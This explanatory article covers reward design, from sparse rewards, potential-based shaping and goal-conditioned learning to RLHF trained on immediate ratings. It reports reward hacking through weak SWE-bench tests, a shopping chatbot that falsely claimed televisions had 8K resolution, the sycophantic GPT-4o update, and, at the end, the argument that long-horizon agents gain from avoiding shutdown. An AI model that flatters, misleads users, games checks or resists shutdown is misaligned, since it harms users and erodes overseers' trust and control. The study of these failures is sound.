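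With 10 or 15 rounds of search per move, the agent stayed near the start in all 100 runs. With 20 rounds, its search extended past the detour, and it always reached the exit. Champion and colleagues also tried adding preferences over positions that took account of the walls, which required knowing the maze in advance. With these preferences, 15 rounds were enough, but 10 still weren't.

Graded rewards can also conflict with the goal. On simulated frozen lakes, an agent had to reach a frisbee. Its reward rose from 0 to 1 as it got closer, and it lost a point each time it stepped on a hole. On one lake, a tree search planner that maximised reward never reached the frisbee, yet it collected almost as much reward as the active inference agent, which did reach it. The shortest safe route to the frisbee passed through an area where rewards were low, so it never had the highest total reward.

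The agent also has to be able to recognise its final goal. In a task with images, the agent had to move shapes towards a particular corner, but it saw their positions only in blocks of eight by eight pixels. If a shape was seven pixels short of the right column, the agent saw it as already in the corner. It achieved 88.5% of the possible score with these blocks and 96.9% with blocks of four by four pixels, which required more memory and computing time.

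### Ruling out moves that can't reach the goal

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, separate the destination from the agent's other preferences. Their agent has an ordinary preference distribution over what it observes along the way and, in addition, an intended state that it should eventually reach. It uses a procedure they call inductive planning:

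1. Start with the intended state and find every state from which one move can reach it.
2. Find every state from which one move can reach any of those, and repeat until the current state is included.
3. Add a large cost to any action that leads to a state from which the agent could no longer arrive in the remaining number of moves.
4. Choose among the other actions by expected free energy as usual.

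For the courier, going back one move from the door adds the two tiles next to it, and going back four moves covers the whole grid. The robot at the start needs four moves, so its next tile must be three moves from the door. "Right" and "down" both qualify. "Up" and "left" would leave it against the wall at the start, so the procedure penalises them. The terminal goal rules out these two moves, and the remaining preferences can decide between right and down.

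This calculation takes little computation because it records only whether a state can lead to the goal, not how likely it is to. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the agent rearranges balls on towers, the software could plan 64 moves back within milliseconds.

Friston and colleagues gave two agents the same 100 puzzles, each with four balls, three towers and a limit of 12 moves. Both agents looked only one move ahead when comparing actions. The agent that preferred observations resembling the target solved puzzles that needed up to four moves and failed on longer ones. An arrangement can look like the target and still be many moves away, so this agent had the same difficulty as the one in the maze. The agent with an intended state solved all 100, including some that needed eight moves or more. There are only 360 possible arrangements, so an ordinary shortest-path search would also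 have solved every puzzle. The result shows how much the extra constraint helps a one-step planner, but not that the method is better than other ways of planning.

They also tried the method on a small version of the video game Pong. An agent without an intended state received random signals whenever it missed the ball and learned to avoid them. On a wide court, where it had to move the paddle early, it managed rallies of only one to four hits. When the researchers made hitting the ball an intended state, the agent reached rallies of four to six hits after about a minute of simulated time and played fluently after three minutes.

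A maze experiment shows how the two kinds of preference interact. The agent had to reach a particular square and preferred to stay on white squares. When this preference was weak, the agent took a shortcut across a black square. When it was strong, the software removed moves onto black squares before planning, and the agent took a route of about 20 steps around them. A courier could protect the fresh paint on the centre tile in the same way if the designer made the preference strong enough.

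Inductive planning requires precise knowledge of where moves lead, because it counts a move as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. Suppose the courier robot still gave each tile a one-in-nine chance of being where an untried move leads, and the threshold was lower. The door would then seem one move away from any tile where the robot had an untried move. Friston and colleagues' puzzle-solving agent avoided this problem because it had learned the permitted moves before it received its first target.

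## Is a single reward at the end enough for a reinforcement learner?

A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing where its moves lead, so it can't work backwards from the door as an agent with that knowledge could. If its only reward is 1 for ending at the door, it has no reason to prefer one move to another until it has reached the door at least once. Whether that reward is enough depends on how the learner could come across it and whether being at the door is all the designer wanted. These requirements can conflict, because a reward that describes the desired outcome more exactly is usually harder to get by accident.

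### How rarely chance succeeds

Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero almost everywhere. On the nine tiles, a courier robot that moves at random reaches the door in 2.3% of its four-move episodes. Suppose we enlarge the grid and always give the robot just enough moves for a shortest route. On a grid with $n$ tiles per side it needs $2n-2$ moves, half of them right and half down, so its chance of success is

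$$\binom{2n-2}{n-1} \Big/ 4^{\,2n-2}.$$

| Grid | Moves | Successful plans | Chance of success | Average episodes to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 6 | 2.3% | 43 |
| 5 × 5 | 8 | 70 | 0.11% | 936 |
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 48,620 | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |

The robot learns nothing from its failures, because it gets a reward of 0 whether it stops one tile short or never leaves the start. Extra moves would help, since a random walk on a small grid eventually visits every tile. But a simple Q-learner learns very little even from its first success, which raises only the value of the last move before the door. The robot has to return to the tile where it made that move before the value can spread one tile further.

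### Paying for progress

The designer can add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, but a careless bonus changes the task. Suppose the robot has 20 moves and the designer gives a reward of 0.3 for every move that brings it closer to the door, on top of the 1 for arriving. The direct route earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2. The robot can also circle the four tiles in the top left corner, where each lap includes two moves towards the door and two away from it. If it walks four laps and then delivers, it earns 12 × 0.3 + 1 = 4.6. Without a time limit or discounting, it would earn more the longer it put off the delivery.

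In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(S_2) - \Phi(S_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0).$$

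Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(S_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of plans is unaffected.

For the courier, the potential could be minus the number of moves to the door, which is −4 at the start and 0 at the door. With no discounting, a move towards the door then earns 1 and a move away costs 1, so a lap earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot even gets a bonus for standing still:

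| Behaviour | Bonuses in order | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a direct route | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Bumps into the wall at the start forever | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, … | 4.0 |

Both plans earn the same total bonus for standing still, so the bonus does not affect which plan scores higher, even though it looks like a mistake. Only the reward for reaching the door differs between them.

The condition about the end of the episode is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot has only three moves, so its best option is to dock at the charger for 0.2. If the designer doesn't reset the final potential, three moves towards the door earn a bonus of 3 and docking earns no bonus, so the robot sets out on a trip it can't finish. With the reset, both plans receive a total bonus of 4, and the 0.2 reward makes docking the better option.

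The guarantee covers only which plan is best, so a learner may still take a long time to find it. The ideal potential for a state is the best return the agent can get from there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 0.729 at the start. The reward and bonus for a correct move then add up to zero, while bumping into the wall at the start brings an immediate penalty of 0.073. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. A poor potential, such as the straight-line distance in a maze, leaves the best route unchanged but may keep sending the learner into dead ends.

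Goal shaping in active inference has no such guarantee. Suppose a reinforcement learner got a reward of 1 for being on the correct tile at each step along the top and right edges. That route would earn 4, while the equally short route along the left and bottom edges would earn only 1. Potential-based shaping would give both routes the same bonus.

### Practising towards one distant goal

Some learners can do without intermediate rewards. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave agents one observation of the finished task and no rewards. In three of the four tasks, the agent controlled a simulated robot arm, and in the fourth it moved a point through a spiral maze.

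| Task | Average trials before first success | Successes by a random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 15,895 | 0 in 600,000 trials |
| Reach the end of a spiral maze | 11,724 | 0 in 400,000 trials |

Their method uses contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. One part of the network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, $\psi(s')$. The product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$ is a score for how likely the agent is to reach $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

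To train the network, the software picks a recorded state and action, one state $s^+$ that came later in the same run, and several unrelated states. Apart from a small correction term, the network minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_j)}},$$

where the sum includes the true future state. If that state scores 2 and three unrelated ones score 0, the network gives the true one a probability of 71%, for a loss of 0.34. The discount factor determines how far ahead the true state lies, with an average of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

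The agent can always learn something from a run, because even a failed one shows how to reach the states it passed through. The agent trains its policy to reach many of these states, but it always aims for the one difficult goal when collecting new experience.

The agents learned to move the hand, then to push the object and finally to pick it up, before they had completed the task once. They also did better than agents that practised on a human-designed mix of easy, medium and hard goals. The choice of algorithm was essential. Standard learners that received a reward only near the goal rarely reached it, and learners with a continuous reward tailored to the task rarely reached it either. The method also worked poorly when Liu and colleagues replaced the two lists of numbers with a single network that took in the state, action and goal together.

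These results show that one goal state can be enough, but a goal state provides more information than a reward given only on success. An observation of the finished task includes the block's position, and the agent can compare that observation with other states from the first trial onward. The reward provides no such information until the agent succeeds.

### How the learner makes its own rewards

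Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why their agents explored so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues later found that the method creates a hidden reward (*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, 2025). Under an assumption about how training aligns the lists of numbers, they proved that the agent maximises the discounted sum of $\psi(s)^\top\psi(g)$, the similarity between each state $s$ it visits and the goal $g$.

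At first, nearly every state looks similar to the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes them less similar to it, so unvisited states become more attractive. Once the agent succeeds, the states along its route become more similar to the goal, and it starts to repeat the route. Bastankhah and colleagues compare this with R-MAX, an older algorithm that assumes every state gives the highest possible reward until experience shows otherwise.

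They also built a version without neural networks, which stores a list of numbers for each state in a table. This version learned the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with the same two phases. When they replaced the lists with a table of similarity scores, one for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The compact lists therefore seem to matter more than the neural network.

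Unlike potential-based shaping, this hidden reward can lead the agent off course. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues changed the representations of one patch to match the goal's. The agent visited the patch much more often and frequently detoured through it even on its way to the real goal. In another test, they gave every state in one room the opposite representation to the goal's. The agent avoided that room and found other routes, both during training and afterwards. A designer could perhaps use this method to keep an agent off a freshly painted floor, though Bastankhah and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

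The evidence on unreachable goals is mixed. Liu and colleagues' agent got stuck heading towards an impossible location in a maze and left much of the maze unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues' simpler agent, which had an imaginary goal, kept moving on to rooms it hadn't visited.

### Harder tasks and self-chosen waypoints

A single goal can also direct a group of agents. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained teams on battles from the video game StarCraft II. The goal was a state such as "all opponents defeated", and each agent chose its own actions based on what it could observe. They report that their method was the only one to earn any reward in four environments, and that it nearly tripled the win rate in a fifth environment. The other methods had access to the same sparse reward. The researchers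 don't claim that their method would beat a well-engineered learner with a carefully designed reward function.

Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, used contrastive learning for much longer tasks. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes in simulation, without rewards, demonstrations or a designer's sequence of easier goals. It learned to stack five in a harder version where it had to grasp and release each cube with a gripper. Two strong exploration methods they tested on cube stacking never succeeded in a billion steps.

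The agent chooses its own waypoints. It represents states as points on a sphere, and the basic idea is to space waypoints evenly along the arc from the current state to the goal. If the state and goal are 90 degrees apart, two waypoints would lie at 30 and 60 degrees. The actual method also rotates the points, because getting from A to B can be harder than getting from B to A. The agent estimates how many waypoints it needs and heads for the furthest one it seems able to reach. It uses fewer as it gets closer to the goal.

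Choosing the number of waypoints for each situation made a large difference. On the eight-cube tower, versions with a fixed number of waypoints or none made little progress. So intermediate goals still help on long tasks, but the designer doesn't have to supply them.

The cube experiments trained the agent on many target structures, so they don't show that one fixed goal is enough for an eight-cube tower. Park and colleagues tested a single fixed goal only in two mazes, where a four-legged robot had to reach the most distant location. Their method did best, and only two of the five alternatives ever succeeded. All these experiments were simulated, and the agent received exact state information rather than camera images.

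*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) still describes exploration under sparse rewards as a fundamental challenge. In each episode, its agent first heads for a subgoal at the edge of the region it has explored, then continues towards the main goal. It picks subgoals that are neither very familiar nor completely new.

### Final answers and intermediate steps in language models

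Developers can train a language model by checking only its final answer, for example by comparing its answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. This reward is sparse, but unlike the courier on a large grid, the model has already learned from a huge amount of text and may solve some of the problems before this training begins.

GRPO, a training method for language models, compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns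 nothing from the question.

Longer tasks make such failures common. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake in 7.7% of attempts, so a group of eight attempts contains a success about 47% of the time. With 200 steps, the agent succeeds about once in 28,500 attempts. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on language model agents and found that outcome-only rewards become less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by developing feedback on individual steps.

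Chen and colleagues cite a study in which Lightman and colleagues compared two kinds of scoring model for mathematics problems. The model trained on judgements of each step did significantly better than the one trained only on final answers, but it required 800,000 human labels. Collecting such labels for every new agent task would be too expensive, so much of the later work is on producing step scores automatically.

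According to Chen and colleagues, automatic scoring models without an independent check tend to reward steps that look plausible rather than correct. Even accurate step scores can cause the same problem as the courier's careless bonus. Suppose a model gets 0.1 for every sound step and 1 for a correct answer. A correct solution in five steps earns 1.5, while 30 sound but pointless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 3. A designer could instead reward each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success. These rewards cancel along the way like differences in potential, so pointless steps add nothing to the total.

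The difference between the two approaches is also smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues report that GRPO implicitly gives credit to individual steps, even though it uses only final rewards. Suppose four of the eight answers in the example begin with the same step, including both correct ones. The scores of those four add up to about +2.3 and the scores of the other four to about −2.3, so training makes that first step more likely.

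Which approach works better may depend on the model. One study in the survey found that smaller models benefited from rewards introduced in stages and from extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards. Chen and colleagues also warn that if developers use similar step scores for training and evaluation, both may mismeasure progress in the same way, so the evaluation would miss the error.

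### Does discounting change a final reward?

Even a reward that comes only at the end can express a preference about time. Adalat and colleagues prove that the effect of discounting depends on when episodes stop. If every episode lasts exactly $H$ steps and the agent gets 1 at the end for success, its expected discounted return is

$$\gamma^H \Pr(\text{success}).$$

The factor $\gamma^H$ is the same for every policy, so discounting doesn't change which one is best. If an episode instead ends at step $T$, as soon as the agent succeeds or fails for good, the expected return is the average over all episodes of $\gamma^T$ for a success and 0 for a failure, so earlier successes count for more.

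Suppose a quick plan succeeds 90% of the time and finishes at step 20, while a careful plan succeeds 95% of the time and finishes at step 80.

| Plan | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$, episode always lasts 100 steps | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$, episode ends on success |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.329 | 0.736 |
| Careful | 0.348 | 0.425 |

When episodes end on success, the careful plan is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9991. A designer who cares only about the chance of success can set $\gamma$ to 1.

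If training requires some discounting, Adalat and colleagues give a bound that limits the distortion. The discounted value falls short of the true probability of success by at most $\xi$ if

$$\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}.$$

To keep the error in a plan's value within 5 percentage points over 100 steps, $\gamma$ must be at least about 0.9995. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error can reach 63 points. Even within the 5-point limit, two plans with similar chances of success can end up in the wrong order. At $\gamma = 0.9995$, a plan that succeeds 93% of the time at step 20 gets a higher value than one that succeeds 95% of the time at step 80.

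The result for fixed-length episodes is about which policy is best, not how easily an agent can learn it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, policies would differ so little in value that a learner could hardly distinguish the differences from noise.

### What a final reward leaves open

A reward for reaching the door doesn't specify the route. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with the two bins, one trained agent pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another agent lifted the block and set it down gently. Both were equally successful by the researchers' measure, but if the block were made of glass, only the second agent's method would be acceptable.

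A final reward also doesn't penalize side effects that don't show up in the final state. While learning, the agents punched the lid of the box and knocked the peg against its surroundings. This is harmless in a simulation that resets after every trial, but it could damage a real workshop.

What the agent should do after it succeeds can be just as unclear. Liu and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the arm got close enough to the goal at any point, so an agent could place the lid, knock it off and still pass. Their training objective was stricter because it favoured spending more time in the goal state. If an episode ends on arrival, the agent gets no feedback about whether it should wait at the door or move out of the way.

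A reward given at the end can still depend on the whole trip, as in the method of Adalat and colleagues. For example, the courier might get its 1 only if it ends at the door without having entered the centre tile. This more exact description of the task would make the reward about three times rarer. Only two of the courier's 256 plans would succeed, so a robot moving at random would need an average of 128 episodes to find one, instead of 43.

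The final check also has to be reliable. Otherwise, an agent can earn a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software problems, uses a check that would allow this. It counts a patch as a solution if the patch passes a set of tests. Chen and colleagues cite an early audit of successful patches, SWE-bench+, which found that about 31% had passed only because the tests were too weak to show whether they were correct. For another 33%, the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Without these cases, the success rate of one leading system fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

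The audit examined benchmark results, so it doesn't show that training taught the system to exploit weak tests. But a developer who used the same tests as a final reward would give the faulty patches full reward. If honest attempts passed 60% of the time and patches tailored to the tests always passed, training would favour the tailored patches.

Even a reliable check misses problems in behavior it doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which reinforcement learning for search tasks made a model worse at following instructions, an unintended effect of the reward.

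## What happens when AI systems are rewarded for immediate approval?

Many requests to a language model have no final answer that software can check, so developers ask people to compare or rate the replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate network learns to predict these judgments, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce replies with high predicted ratings. A rating is a final reward, like the courier's 1 for reaching the door, but people usually give it before the reply has had most of its effects.

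### The horizon in a rating

RLHF, like most language model training, rarely uses discounting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links this to treating a whole reply as one action with a single reward, a practice that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes. Discounting may become relevant again for models that browse the web or run code, because they act in separate steps.

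Effects that appear after the rating don't change the reward, even without discounting. Suppose a flattering reply gets a rating of 1 and a frank one gets 0.8, but the flattery leads the user to make a decision that leaves them worse off by 0.01 a day for the next 100 days. If we count this later harm as well as the ratings, the frank reply is better by 0.8. But training uses only the ratings, so it favours the flattering reply whatever the discount factor.

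Raters can try to allow for later costs, but then the reward depends on their forecast, which they base partly on the reply itself. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a model can therefore earn a high rating either by giving advice that works out well or by leading people to expect that it will.

They also bound how much a rater can miss, using the same kind of bound as for the error from cutting off a discounted sum. If the rater sees the first $N$ steps of what follows a conversation, the later steps can account for at most a fraction $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference in value between two replies, where $\gamma$ is the user's own discount factor. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to $N = 0$. For a user with a daily discount factor of 0.99, this maximum fraction is 99% under ordinary RLHF, 73% if the rater sees the first 30 days, and about 2.5% if the rater sees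 a year.

### Rating a purchase before and after the outcome

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping advice. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three options or nothing. Only the chatbot has the full list of features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has −1. Otherwise, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer pays. A customer who pays $1,860 when a suitable television costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

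A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two conversations had better service. It gave immediate feedback without knowing how the purchase turned out, but gave hindsight feedback after learning whether the product had the required feature. The table gives results for one small model, Llama 2 7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps generating new replies and scoring them.

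| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate feedback, PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, ratings rose while utility fell. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did. After training with hindsight, it correctly said that none did. Under immediate feedback, PPO did more damage than DPO, perhaps because it searches more actively for high ratings and so finds more ways to raise false hopes.

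Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with chatbots based on a slightly newer model, Llama 3 8B. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and could return it. Finally, all participants rated the service again.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
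| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a developer looking only at those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot with immediate feedback, these ratings had no detectable correlation with utility.

This is good evidence that immediate ratings can cause the problem, because the two chatbots differed only in when the judge gave its feedback. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is in current commercial assistants, because the models were small, the experimenters assigned the requirements, and the success of a purchase depended on a single fact. The training feedback also came from a language model, although its preferences matched those of a human majority in all ten scenarios the researchers checked.

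Feedback given in hindsight also can't reflect what the customer never finds out. In one conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Liang and colleagues attribute such failures to feedback that contains no information about the products the customer didn't buy.

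### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

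A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several reward signals and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small shift in weights can make a flattering reply earn more reward than a frank one. Suppose the frank reply scores 0.3 higher on the primary signal but 0.5 lower on user ratings. The flattering reply then earns the higher combined reward once user ratings have more than 37.5% of the total weight.

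Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users, with good results in their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and use of the model. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on much the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal, so it was unlikely to expose that signal's faults.

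The case shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI was assessing its own mistake soon after making it, had made several changes at once, and published no comparison that isolated the effect of user ratings. The harm also appeared soon enough for OpenAI to recognise it after two days of general use, and a test of single replies might have caught it before release. The company promised such tests and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

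Ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations without reading them. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues note that these ratings could reflect a real wish to defer to the assistant rather than a mistake.

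### Effects over weeks and months

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train models with users' long-term well-being in mind. The researchers, all at Google, compare the immediate benefits of AI use with its possible long-term harms in four areas.

| Area | Immediate benefit | Possible cost of long use |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacity | Less mental effort, faster work | Weaker critical thinking, memory and expertise |
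| Social health | Companionship, practice for difficult conversations | Less tolerance for friction with people, social withdrawal |
| Affective well-being | Comfort at any hour | Emotional dependence, less resilience |
| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore without being judged | Less trust in one's own judgment, less sense of owning one's work |

Denton and colleagues synthesize other people's research. Their evidence ranges from a year-long study of cancer specialists, whose expertise gradually eroded after initial productivity gains, to speculation about how chatbots might change collective memory. They don't show that training on short-term ratings caused these harms, and they write that such training isn't the only cause.

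In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) measured chatbots' effects over three weeks. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT‑4o. Participants with a chatbot were each to have 12 conversations on personal topics chosen because uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

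Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, and felt better and more understood afterwards. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. The researchers found no difference between the groups in how much time they spent with other people or how well they felt those people understood them.

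The effect on social satisfaction is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The result also needs replication because the researchers registered this measure as exploratory. They used instructions to make the chatbot sycophantic, so the study shows how sycophancy may affect people but didn't test how training on ratings affects a model.

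It also suggests that collecting ratings for longer wouldn't solve the problem. The sycophantic chatbot kept its advantage throughout the three weeks, so the combined ratings from all 12 conversations would still have favoured it. Ibrahim and colleagues found the downside only because they asked about life outside the conversations.

### When behaviour doesn't show what people want

In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. It is hard to say whether a developer should take that choice at face value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to one faced by a party host whose guest has finished a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

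They model a user of an online platform as two selves, one impulsive and one reflective, and treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. (Hyperbolic discounting is one possible source of such a conflict.) The user views items one at a time. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth $v$ on average, and viewing it costs $W$, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. Once it has lost interest, the user leaves unless the impulsive self wants another item, which happens with probability $p$ each time. The average length of a session is then

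$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p},$$

and its average value to the user is

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the reflective self is interested, and the second covers the time when only the impulsive self keeps the user there. If the value is negative, the reflective self decides not to visit. With $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the results are as follows.

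| $p$ | Average items viewed | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0, the user stays away | 0 |

A platform that raised $p$ and measured only session length would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only $p$ changes, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user exactly zero value.

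The platform can't tell this from session length alone. If it had left $p$ at 0 and raised $q$ to about 0.93 with more interesting content, sessions would also have averaged 15 items, but the user would have got a value of 7.5. Appealing to the impulsive self isn't always bad, because the same content may please both selves. Suppose $v$ rises with $p$, from 1.5 at $p = 0$ to 2.5 at $p = 1$. The user then does best at a $p$ of about 0.68, with 12 items and a value of 9.7. Sessions are longest, at about 24 items, when the value has fallen back to zero.

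Return visits are only a little more informative, since the user in this model keeps coming back until the value falls below zero. According to Denton and colleagues, real recommender systems moved from counting clicks to measuring long-term engagement and retention, but these measures often failed to address problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse.

The model is about streams of content, but users could give a comforting reply a thumbs-up just as impulsively as they view one more item. Its weak point is the assumption that the reflective self is always right about what the user wants. Someone who prefers a reassuring chatbot may still prefer it after careful thought.

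### Can developers reward later outcomes?

Later outcomes take time and many people to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction, a developer would need about 390 people to use each version of a model for three weeks. Denton and colleagues say such outcomes are also hard to trace to a model's behaviour, because so much else happens in users' lives. Randomly assigning people to versions of a model shows whether the version affected the outcome, but not which of the 12 conversations did.

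Finding 800 volunteers shouldn't be difficult for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Three-week trials may be too slow to provide rewards during training, but a developer could use them to choose between finished versions or to check whether quick ratings predict anything that matters later.

Simulated outcomes avoid the wait, but they can be wrong. Liang and colleagues say their simulator predicts outcomes without access to the chatbot's conversation, so the chatbot can't influence the forecast the way it can influence a customer's. Accuracy also mattered less than one might expect. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still produced a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator.

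This answers only part of the objection, because a simulator can also make consistent errors. If it always predicted that extended warranties would pay off, training would favour replies that sold warranties. Predicting how a month of advice will affect someone's friendships is also much harder than checking a television's resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations with several stages may need more than a simple simulation.

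Another objection to training for users' long-term good is that the developer has to decide what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system may disempower users if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs, even if it is well-intentioned. Denton and colleagues agree that no single idea of well-being should replace people's immediate preferences, since standards differ between cultures.

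Asking the same people again later, when they know more, is less paternalistic because it relies on their own judgment. It works when people can recognise what went wrong. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had drafted and often regretted it immediately. In another group of about 50, users adopted elaborate false beliefs that the assistant had validated, and most kept believing them, so they would probably have rated the assistant well later too.

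Developers could also let users choose a chatbot's personality. After withdrawing the GPT‑4o update, OpenAI planned to offer several default personalities. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because most of their participants chose the sycophantic chatbot even after trying the alternatives. Overriding that choice would be paternalistic if people still want the sycophantic chatbot on reflection. But relying on immediate ratings favours what users want just after reading a reply over what they may want a month later.

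Rewarding later satisfaction could also create a new problem, because a system could raise a user's satisfaction next month either by giving better advice or by gradually making the user easier to please. The longer the period that counts towards the reward, the more the system can gain from changing the user, which is one reason to consider short horizons as a safeguard.

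## Is it safer to give an agent only short-term goals?

An agent that optimizes for next month's ratings can gain from changing the user, and one that optimizes for next year's rewards can gain from staying switched on. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. Most of the benefit of doing so comes later, so an agent that gives little weight to later rewards has less reason to do either.

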